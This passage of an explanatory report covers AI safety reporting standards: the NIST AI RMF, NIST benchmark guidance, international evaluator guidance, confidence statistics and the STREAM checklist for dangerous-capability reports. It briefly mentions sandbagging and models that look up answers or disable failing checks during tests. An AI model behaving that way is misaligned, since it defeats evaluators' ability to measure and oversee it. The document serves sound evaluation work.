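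Under Govern, Alder names the executive who accepted this risk (Govern 2.3). The company puts all of the above in its model report and warns business customers about the weakness on fraud (Govern 4.2). It keeps the exact wording of the successful requests private because publishing it would help fraudsters.

Readers can now judge Alder's claim much better because they know what Alder was worried about, why it considered the result good enough, and which tests are missing. A bank considering the model for customer service would know to run its own fraud tests first.

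### A second developer with a different test

Birch, also invented, sells a coding agent to companies. It uses the same headings and is just as candid, but it tests something else:

| Heading | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (Map 1.1) | Chat assistant for the public | Coding agent for vetted companies |
| Risk tolerance (Map 1.5) | Model answers at most 3% of harmful requests | Model gives in on at most 10% of harmful tasks |
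| Metric (Measure 1.1) | Share of requests refused on one attempt | Share of tasks refused on all of ten attempts |
| Not measured (Measure 1.1) | Persistent attackers, long conversations, other languages | Any harm other than hacking |
| Assessors (Measure 1.3) | Staff from another team | Outside red-teamers |
| Test set and tools (Measure 2.1) | 1,000 written requests, safeguards on, graded by a language model | 400 agent tasks, filters off, graded by security specialists |
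| Result | 98% refused | 91% refused |
| Release decision (Manage 1.1) | Release with a new fraud filter | Release with monitoring of customers' use |
| Remaining risk (Manage 1.4) | Fraud requests, with an untested filter | Persistent attackers who get past the filters |

Both developers met their own tolerances and released their models. Alder has the higher score, but Birch gave its attackers ten attempts and turned the filters off.

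Adjusting for the number of attempts doesn't show which model is safer. Suppose Alder sent each of its requests ten times. If every request had an independent 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, all ten attempts would fail for about 82% of the requests. If the same 20 requests succeeded every time and the others never did, all ten attempts would fail for 98%. Birch's 91% lies between these figures, so readers could not rank the two models even if the tasks were equally hard and the filters made no difference.

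The shared headings help readers see that the scores are not comparable, and why. A regulator could ask Alder to run a ten-attempt test, or ask Birch for results with its filters on. But the AI RMF gives neither company a reason to choose the other's test, and neither has violated it. The AI RMF is at most a loose format standard. In the earlier example of salt in soup, it would list the topics for the label but not set the unit, the laboratory method or the limit.

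### From headings to a reporting form

NIST expected organisations to adapt the framework through profiles, which are versions for a particular technology, sector or use. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, distinguishes "current" profiles, which describe a system's present risks and the measures against them, from "target" profiles, which set out long-range goals. A developer that published both would show readers how far it was from meeting its own goals.

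NIST published its own profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024. NIST describes it as a cross-sector companion to the AI RMF. About ten pages describe risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and some 35 suggest actions for managing them. The profile covers 12 risks and 211 actions, according to a contributor's summary. The risks include easier cyberattacks and "confabulation", meaning false or misleading output.

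A common list of 12 risks could make model reports easier to compare, because readers could check which risks each developer had addressed. Alder's refusal test, for instance, provides no evidence about confabulation. But two developers can address the same risk with different tests, as Alder and Birch did, and a list of suggested actions doesn't make their results comparable.

A consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups working with NIST tried to go further, with a form that organisations could fill in. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) reports that members presented findings in December 2024 on a "voluntary reporting template" for NIST AI 600-1, meant to help organisations share data and analysis about how they manage risk. The consortium had more than 290 members at the time, so the template had a large potential audience,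 but NIST named no company that had completed one. A template based on NIST AI 600-1 would most naturally record which of the suggested actions an organisation had taken. That would be useful for comparing effort, but much less useful for comparing how safe the models are.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a more demanding profile for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, single out a set of steps as the minimum that users of the profile should take. Developers should:

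- set risk-tolerance thresholds (Map 1.5);
- identify foreseeable misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons (Map 1.1), and whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe (Map 5.1);
- use red-teams and adversarial testing (Measure 1.1);
- keep track of important risks even if they cannot yet measure them (Measure 1.1 and 3.2);
- check all of these steps again when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release (Manage 1.1);
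- include the risks they have found in model cards, system cards or other reports (Govern 4.2).

Alder could fill in NIST's headings without asking anyone to attack its safeguards, but it would have to do so to meet the Berkeley minimum. The profile also covers sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Barrett and colleagues are more explicit than NIST about publication. They want developers to document which safeguards they considered, explain their choices, and share much of this documentation publicly. Developers can leave out details that would help attackers, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them. Alder's decision to withhold the successful fraud requests is consistent with this, although Alder had no outside auditor to show them to.

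The Berkeley team has tried out the guidance on existing models and published the trial separately. Such a trial can show that the profile is workable, but not that developers have adopted it. The profile is voluntary, like NIST's own documents.

### NIST's draft documentation templates

NIST has since drafted templates for public documentation, separately from the AI RMF. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026) proposes one template for datasets and one for models. NIST calls the document a "zero draft", meaning a preliminary text that it will give to a standards committee.

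The model template has eight main fields. Only the one that identifies the model is required. A field on the developer's governance practices is recommended, and the other six, including the field for evaluation, are optional. A developer can conform to the template without publishing any evaluation results, but if it does publish them, it must put them in the evaluation field. An annex offers a default profile with more detailed fields and more requirements. Developers can replace this profile with another if it doesn't suit them.

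Amironesei and Dunietz kept the main templates flexible to suit every kind of model and organisation. They also point out that information about evaluation results can help malicious users as well as legitimate ones. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither requires leaving the whole evaluation field optional for the most capable models. A developer can report how many requests it tested and whether its filters were on without revealing much that would help malicious users.

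The draft also defines a model narrowly. The definition includes the architecture and the parameters (the numbers learned in training) but excludes separate components such as filters that check the model's output. Birch tested its model without filters, so its 91% fits the template. Alder's 98% is a result for a wider system and would need an adapted template. According to the draft, practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, and it asks reviewers how to include such components without having to cover everything else. This is a serious gap for safety results because users encounter the model with its filters on.

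The draft has its own profiles, which could close some of these gaps. Anyone can write a profile, and it can add to the template's requirements but not relax them. It can make an optional field required, add more detailed fields, or require information under certain conditions. For example, a profile for advanced chatbots could require any developer that publishes a refusal rate to state the number of attempts, the active safeguards and the grading method.

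NIST asked for comments on the draft by 16 September 2026. It plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in a joint group of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If the group accepts the proposal, its members will negotiate the text, and NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". An international standard could therefore differ considerably from the draft, though it would still be voluntary.

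### ISO standards for managing AI

The existing ISO and IEC standards for AI risk concern how an organisation is run. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and is closer to the AI RMF. Barrett and colleagues treat the two as related sources of general, voluntary guidance that need adapting for developers of general-purpose models. Organisations use ISO/IEC 23894 as advice and do not obtain a certificate for following it.

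Alder and Birch could both earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without changing their tests. The certificate would give readers some assurance that each company had a procedure for assessing risks and that somebody had checked it. This is useful because a developer with no such procedure is more likely to overlook a danger or lose track of a known weakness. But a well-run company can still choose an easy test, and the certificate gives no assurance about the 98% or the 91%.

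### Outcomes without metrics or thresholds

The main criticism of the AI RMF as a basis for disclosure is that it describes good outcomes without specifying how to measure them or what result is good enough. Measure 2.6, for example, calls for evidence that a system's remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, but under Map 1.5 the organisation sets that tolerance itself. A developer whose model answers 4% of harmful requests could therefore meet the standard by setting its tolerance at 5%.

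NIST deliberately left these choices open. It writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on the application and changes over time. Where no guidelines exist, NIST says organisations should set a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. It noted that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game metrics, oversimplify them or rely on them in unexpected ways.

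These reasons are convincing for a framework that has to cover everything from medical software to crop forecasting, because no single error rate would make sense for every use. The reasons are weaker for the most advanced general-purpose models. A handful of developers are testing these models for many of the same dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a common test or limit is at least conceivable.

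NIST sets one qualitative limit. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. However, NIST gives no test for deciding when a catastrophic risk is present, so two developers could see the same result and disagree about whether to stop.

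Defenders of the framework can reply that metrics and thresholds belong in profiles. A profile covers a narrower range of systems, so its writers can be more specific without imposing unsuitable rules on everyone else. This might work for NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure. NIST reports on its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* that it released a concept note in April 2026 and that the profile will point operators towards specific risk-management practices. Power grid operators, for example, may already have safety limits that a profile could refer to.

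The reply is sound in principle, but the profiles for generative and general-purpose AI do not yet provide common numbers. NIST AI 600-1 suggests actions, and Barrett and colleagues include thresholds among their minimum steps, but their example is NIST's own sentence about stopping when catastrophic risks are present. Developers still have to decide how that sentence applies to a particular test result.

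To compare chatbots fairly, a profile that set a numerical threshold would also have to specify the requests, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the grading method. Suppose a profile required only that chatbots refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. Alder would pass and Birch would fail, although Birch ran the harder test. Adding the test details would make the profile a procedure standard as well as a threshold standard. NIST addresses parts of this problem in separate documents on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2 and NIST AI 800-3.

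A profile that only required developers to state these settings would be easier to agree on, and developers could adopt it before anyone had settled which tests are best. It would prevent a less candid company from publishing the 98% without the information needed to interpret it, though it would not make Alder's and Birch's scores comparable.

The AI RMF does not itself give developers a reason to take part in standardised disclosure. NIST acknowledges that using the framework alone will not provide the right incentives, which have to come from an organisation's leadership and culture. Incentives could also come from customers, if they ask for a completed profile before buying, and from existing laws that give weight to national standards.

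### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST says on its website that a revised version is in progress. NIST originally planned to hold a formal review by 2028.

The revision follows the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This directly affects Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and probably parts of Map 1.2, on the make-up of the teams that assess a system. The subcategories on test sets, risk tolerance, release decisions and remaining risk do not concern these subjects, so the instructions alone would leave most of the headings for disclosing a safety result intact, although NIST may make other changes.

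NIST has also begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Its topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017 and was last modified on 30 September 2026, has the new term as its title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. The new term does not limit the guidance to extremely capable systems. The *Cyber SI Profile*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offers advice to organisations "regardless of where they are on their SI journey", including those that do not use the technology yet.

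Developers that organise a report by the AI RMF's headings should state which version they used. NIST plans to change the first digit of the version number for major revisions and the second for minor ones. If NIST deleted Govern 3 and renumbered the later categories, a reference to Govern 4.2 in an older report could point to the wrong subcategory.

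## Guidance on running and reporting benchmark tests

The AI RMF leaves developers to choose their own tests and how to run them. NIST covers running tests in separate guidance, starting with automated benchmarks, in which a program or a language model scores the answers. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers the process from choosing a benchmark to publishing the result. NIST AI 800-3, from February, covers the statistics. An international network of government AI institutes and its Canadian member have since published their own guidance. All of these documents are voluntary.

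### The three stages of NIST AI 800-2

The draft comes from NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, then called CAISI and renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, identifies the main audience as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

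Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's numbered practices. In the first stage, testers define the evaluation's objective (Practice 1.1) and select a benchmark that meets it (Practice 1.2). The objective affects what they should measure. For a high-stakes risk, for example, a model's best or worst performance may matter more than its average.

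In the second stage, testers design a protocol, run the test, track the results and look for bugs (Practices 2.1 to 2.4). The protocol includes all the procedures for the test, such as prompts, settings and scoring. NIST gives four design principles: comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict, as they did when ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed over the harness for ARC-AGI-3.

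In the third stage, testers analyse the results (Practice 3.1), share details and data (Practice 3.2) and report suitably qualified claims (Practice 3.3). A report that followed the draft would state:

- the objective, and why the benchmark suits it;
- the protocol settings, such as the prompt format and the number of trials per question;
- the uncertainty of the score;
- anything that could change the score but that the uncertainty estimate leaves out, such as the wording of the prompt;
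- the overall score and, ideally, the result for each question;
- the limits of what the result supports.

NIST also describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did in a test, as an emerging practice.

A report that follows NIST's draft would fix many of the omissions that make published scores hard to compare. But the draft mostly helps testers make and document their own choices, so two developers who follow it can still publish scores that are not comparable. It also concentrates on capabilities, so it suits a hacking benchmark better than Alder's refusal test, though NIST says many of the practices apply to other properties too.

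### What commenters objected to

The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the international network's July guidance still cites the initial draft. Staffing may be part of the reason. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, so the known objections are those that commenters published themselves.

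Princeton's researchers praise the draft's structure but argue that it relies too much on accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. They want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, with four parts:

- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with changes, such as rephrased instructions or a failed connection.
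- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules and how severe the consequences are.

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of the first three parts of reliability barely improved. Princeton University calls the findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks. The findings also predate the models of 2026.

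The draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton's researchers, who ran each task five times, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their case is strong for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep trying. Alder's single-attempt test, for example, could not show whether the same 20 requests would succeed every time. Results for each request across several runs would show this.

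Princeton's researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, some of the official answers are wrong. A model that confidently solves one of these tasks looks overconfident because the benchmark marks its correct answer as wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every model.

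Third, they ask NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating agent safety. They used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which a reader could not have discovered from the final accuracy scores.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the separate problem that insurers, regulators and certification bodies increasingly use evaluation results. It recommends that NIST address testing for certification, consider readers without technical training, and treat behavioural safety as its own field. The last recommendation would be the most useful for model reports, since many of their safety results concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

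### The international network's guidance for outside testers

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), adapts NIST's draft for testers outside the companies that build the models. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya.

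NAAIMES covers only existing automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, even automated refusal tests. It also leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, agent tasks, assessments that need subject experts, and human uplift studies. Of the four kinds of evaluation in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, only benchmarks are clearly within its scope. ProtocolQA would qualify, but Alder's refusal test and Birch's agent tasks would not. The scope is limited this way because automated tests will probably be among the first that new outside testers run. NAAIMES adds that many of its practices also apply to agent tasks.

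Within this scope, NAAIMES gives more specific guidance than NIST's general principle of comparability. It separates how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do, since one prompt may not suit every model. Allowing these differences is sensible when testing for dangerous capabilities, though it relies on testers putting similar effort into every model.

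Such effort can also inflate a score. A tester who keeps rewriting prompts until a model does well on 200 questions may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers use the first, of perhaps two to five questions, to explore how the model behaves. They use the second, typically 70–80% of the questions, to improve the prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score and do not look at them beforehand. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark would need a smaller share of its questions for tuning.

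NAAIMES also wants testers to keep a detailed record of each run:

| Setting | What testers should record |
|---|---|
| Sampling, which controls how randomly the model picks its words | The values chosen, and why |
| Reasoning effort | The level used, reported with the result |
| Provider, meaning the company running the model | Its name and any known details, since providers can run the same model with different limits or numerical precision |
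| Safeguards | Whether they were on, why, and any attempts to bypass them |
| Trials | The number per question, and how the testers combined them |
| Changes to the protocol | What changed, why, and how it affected the results |
| Versions | The exact model and evaluation code |

If a language model grades the answers, testers should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. They should also keep full logs of what the tested model and the grader did. The logs help testers find cases where a model looked up the answers online or disabled a failing check.

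To catch a badly configured model, NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with scores from the developer or other published tests and investigating large discrepancies. This could make the check less independent, because a tester who looks for mistakes only when a result differs from the developer's is more likely to end up agreeing with the developer. Preregistration offers some protection, because testers write and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. NAAIMES defines preregistration in its glossary and regards it as best practice.

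### Which details to publish and which to withhold

NAAIMES follows the first two of NIST's stages and leaves out the interpretation of results. *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers the third stage. This post comes from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute. It is also broader than the NAAIMES document, because its principles apply to every kind of evaluation and to developers as well as outside testers.

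ISED wants every evaluator to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest is particularly relevant for outside testers, because readers of a model report already know that the developer has an interest in the result but may not know that it paid the tester.

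ISED's default is for evaluators to be as transparent as possible. Exceptions include dangerous test material and any detail of a successful attack that would help others repeat it. For dangerous material, such as questions and answers about making weapons, evaluators should instead explain how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps provide invented examples.

The third exception is for questions that could end up in a later model's training data. A model that has seen the questions may score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. ISED thinks evaluators would have to keep a large proportion of a test private to reduce this risk substantially, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training data. But outsiders cannot repeat a private test. ISED suggests that impartial bodies, such as the institutes in the network, could hold the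 private questions and run the tests themselves.

These exceptions conflict with Princeton's request for transcripts. A transcript of a successful attack shows how the model broke a rule, but it could also serve as instructions for the next attacker. ISED would address this by giving different readers different levels of detail. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments could see more sensitive material, and the developer could receive the full findings to fix the weakness. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the public would have to trust someone else's reading of the most important transcripts.

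ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more often, and it links to one from the American centre. However, it warns that overly rigid rules could encourage developers to game them.

### A new draft on uplift studies

NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November, it released an initial public draft on human uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order now requires federal agencies to use the new term, as the National Institutes of Health explains in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

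The draft covers a kind of evaluation that NIST AI 800-2 and the NAAIMES document both omit. Common guidance would be especially useful for choosing a baseline, such as the 2023 tools that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview.

### Standard errors

NIST, NAAIMES and ISED all want evaluators to report uncertainty. Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, since a model could have done better or worse on another set of the same kind. The usual measure of it is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

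For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Marks of 1 and 0 have a variance of p(1−p), and averaging n independent marks divides that variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result. At a score of 50% on 200 questions, this gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 43% to 57%.

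Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. This is a problem for the three-way split that NAAIMES recommends. If testers keep only 20–30% of a 200-question benchmark (40 to 60 questions) for the final score, the standard error for a score of 50% rises to between 6.5 and 7.9 percentage points. The split removes one source of error but increases sampling error, so it works best with large benchmarks.

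The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%, where many safety results lie. It gives a standard error of zero for Alder's perfect score on weapons requests. The upper limit of about 3% on Alder's failure rate comes from a different calculation. A model that answers 3% of such requests would still refuse 100 in a row about 5% of the time.

The difference between two models' scores is subject to the errors in both. Suppose two models each have a true score of 50%, and two testers each score one of them on their own 200 questions from the same large pool. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. A gap of more than 5 points would therefore arise by chance about a third of the time. The gap would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

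The error is usually smaller if both testers use the same questions. Separate sets may differ in difficulty by chance, but an easy question in a shared set tends to help both models, so much of its effect cancels out when the testers subtract one score from the other. Suppose that, of 200 questions, both models get 75 right, both get 75 wrong, and each gets a different 25 of the remaining 50 right. The difference between their scores depends only on those 50 questions, and its standard error is √50/200, or 3.5 points instead of 5. A gap of more than 5 points would then arise by chance about 16% of the time.

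To calculate this smaller error, readers need to know which questions each model got right, not just the two overall scores. This is a good reason to follow NIST's advice to consider publishing results for each question.

ISED gives the example of a model that scores 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. It says a second model that scores 87% may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. This is right for 100 questions. Even if the second model answered all the same questions correctly plus four more, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. With 1,000 separate questions for each model, however, the intervals would still overlap slightly, yet a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Because overlap is not a reliable test in general, developers should report a confidence interval for the difference itself.

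A small standard error also does not make two scores comparable. In CVE Rediscovery, which has 1,829 vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by 8 points, with a standard error of about 1 point on the difference. The selection of vulnerabilities is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, but different tools or safeguards still could, because the standard error does not measure their effect.

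### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A benchmark score can estimate a model's accuracy on the questions in the test or on similar questions outside it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. The two estimates are often similar, but their uncertainty differs.

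Suppose a model gives the same answers every time it takes a 200-question test, and half of them are right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is also about 50%, but with a standard error of 3.5 points, because another 200 questions could have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the simple formula is valid for generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular benchmark but not on the wider set of questions.

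Repeating the questions reduces the standard error only if the model's answers vary. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, asking each of the 200 questions ten times reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.1. For the model that always gives the same answers, the standard error of its generalised accuracy stays at 3.5 points unless new questions are added.

Safety claims usually concern generalised accuracy, since few real requests will match the ones in a test. But generalised accuracy extends only to requests similar to those tested, and no statistical method can correct for attackers who write very different ones.

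Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a method that is common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance p of a right answer depends on the ability of the AI model and the easiness of the question:

log(p/(1−p)) = ability + easiness

A model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with an easiness of 1 and a 27% chance with one of −1. For a model with an ability of 1, the chances on the same questions are 88% and 50%. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each AI model but treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. Analysing several AI models together helps show which questions are hard.

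Keller and colleagues used a mixed model to analyse results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). In NIST's GPQA-Diamond example, the mixed model produced similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods, but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as how difficulty varies among the questions. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, but if the assumptions are wrong, the intervals could be misleading.

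The method also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A developer that relies on human labels to pick "expert-level" questions could therefore misjudge how hard its test is for a model.

Tests with the same average score can differ in how consistently models answer a repeated question, which is closely related to Princeton's point about consistency. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent when they repeated the same question. On the logic task, they varied less between questions and more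 between attempts at the same question. If these were tests of harmful requests, repeated attempts would help an attacker more on the second test, despite the same average score.

None of the three benchmarks is a safety test, but *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical model to tests that include SafetyBench and BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The researchers asked each question several times under different conditions, such as with and without search, so their model includes a separate term for each question. Without these terms, the analysis would have treated repeated answers to one question as independent evidence.

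The researchers also corrected their main results for the number of comparisons they made. Model reports often contain dozens of comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 comparisons between equally good models will produce one false positive on average. Developers should therefore state how many comparisons they made, including the ones they left out of the report.

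## A checklist for reports on dangerous capabilities

Unlike the NIST and NAAIMES guidance, which was written for people who run tests, STREAM is also for people who read the results. An outsider can check a finished report against the checklist's 28 items, marking each as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The items begin with the danger that prompted a test and end with the decision the developer made afterwards.

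McCaslin, an independent researcher, developed the checklist with seven colleagues from METR, Stanford University, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for judging reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors expanded it separately, merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. They consulted the companies partly to limit the work for safety teams, which often write model reports on a tight release schedule.

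The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. Benchmarks are common in model reports, and national security researchers have studied chemical and biological misuse for a long time. There also seems to be more agreement about which AI capabilities would be dangerous in this field than in many others. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the checklist to cybersecurity or to AI systems that improve themselves.

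### Items about the test and its result

Twenty-two of the items concern what the developer tested, how it ran the test and what it found. Some are alternatives, so a single test rarely needs all of them:

| Group | What the developer states | Mistake this helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability tested, and the kind of attacker and attack it could help | Taking a good score in general biology as evidence about a particular attack |
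| Threat relevance | An example question and answer, and whether they are typical | Imagining a harder or easier test than the real one |
| Test construction | The number of questions, and how the testers chose them if they used only part of a benchmark | Treating a few hand-picked questions as the whole benchmark |
| Test construction | The answer format, the scoring and any changes to the original method | Comparing scores from two versions of a test |
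| Test construction | Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it | Blaming the model for errors in the key |
| Grading by people (three items) | Who the graders were, how they worked and how far they agreed | Taking one person's opinion for expert consensus |
| Grading by a model (three items) | The grading model, its instructions and how well its grades matched other graders' | Mistaking the grader's bias for the tested model's ability |
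| Elicitation | The version tested | Applying an early version's score to the released model |
| Elicitation | The active safeguards, and any attempts to get around them | Taking a refusal for a lack of ability |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits on computation | Taking a half-hearted attempt for the model's best |
| Performance | The average or highest score, whichever is more relevant | Overlooking a rare dangerous answer behind a mild average |
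| Performance | The uncertainty and the number of runs | Taking noise for a real difference |
| Performance | Results under other test conditions | Assuming the published score is the most worrying one |
| Human baseline (three items) | Who took part, how they scored, and their time, tools and incentives | Taking "expert level" at face value |
| No human baseline (two items) | Why there is none, and another point of comparison | Judging a score of 60% with nothing to compare it to |

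The model report itself has to include all of this. For example, a developer that uses a published benchmark has to restate the human baseline from the benchmark's original paper. This adds some work, but readers then don't have to assemble the evidence from several documents.

A report should state which safeguards were switched on for each test, because a general description of the model may not be precise enough. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model has "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but a few pages later it says the model has no safeguards. A reader who relied on either statement could misunderstand a test of the model.

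A human baseline can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If people have too little time, lack the usual tools or have no reason to try hard, they score badly and the model looks more dangerous by comparison. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts have up to eight hours for a test and receive $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores.

Developers without a human baseline can compare the model with earlier ones instead. However, each new model may then look only slightly more capable than the last, even as capabilities approach a dangerous level.

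### Items about the developer's conclusion

The other six items are more unusual, because they concern how the developer decided what the results meant.

For each test, developers state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose these scores before running the test. An easy test can rule a capability out. If a model cannot answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, it probably cannot guide someone through the work itself. But a high score on the same test doesn't rule the capability in, because the real work is harder. To rule a capability in, a test has to be about as demanding as the real task. If a report leaves out this information, readers could take a high score on an easy test as proof of danger, or a low score on an extremely hard one as proof of safety.

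Capabilities become harder to rule out as models improve and pass the easy tests. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, the company's current policy puts less emphasis on these thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A developer with such a policy can still satisfy the item for a minor test by stating that the test played little part in its assessment. But if no single test is decisive, readers need a better explanation of how the developer combined the results.

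McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state their overall conclusion, the actions that followed from it and how much each test contributed, since a long list of tests can otherwise suggest that they all support the conclusion equally. The summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card gives the conclusion and the action. Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one, and it keeps the biological safeguards it used for the previous Fable model.

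#### Falsification conditions

Developers also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, particularly what would have led them to assign a higher risk level. For full credit, they state whether they registered these conditions beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In another invented example, a developer sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing and promises to raise the risk level if at least three are met. One condition is that the model outperforms the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

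This makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result. A test of Mythos 5.1 on running online influence campaigns illustrates the problem, although STREAM doesn't currently cover that subject. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. These are good reasons to doubt the test, but they would also have applied to a reassuring score. Readers can therefore trust a decision to set a result aside more if the developer stated beforehand when it would do so.

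#### Forecasts, time and disagreements

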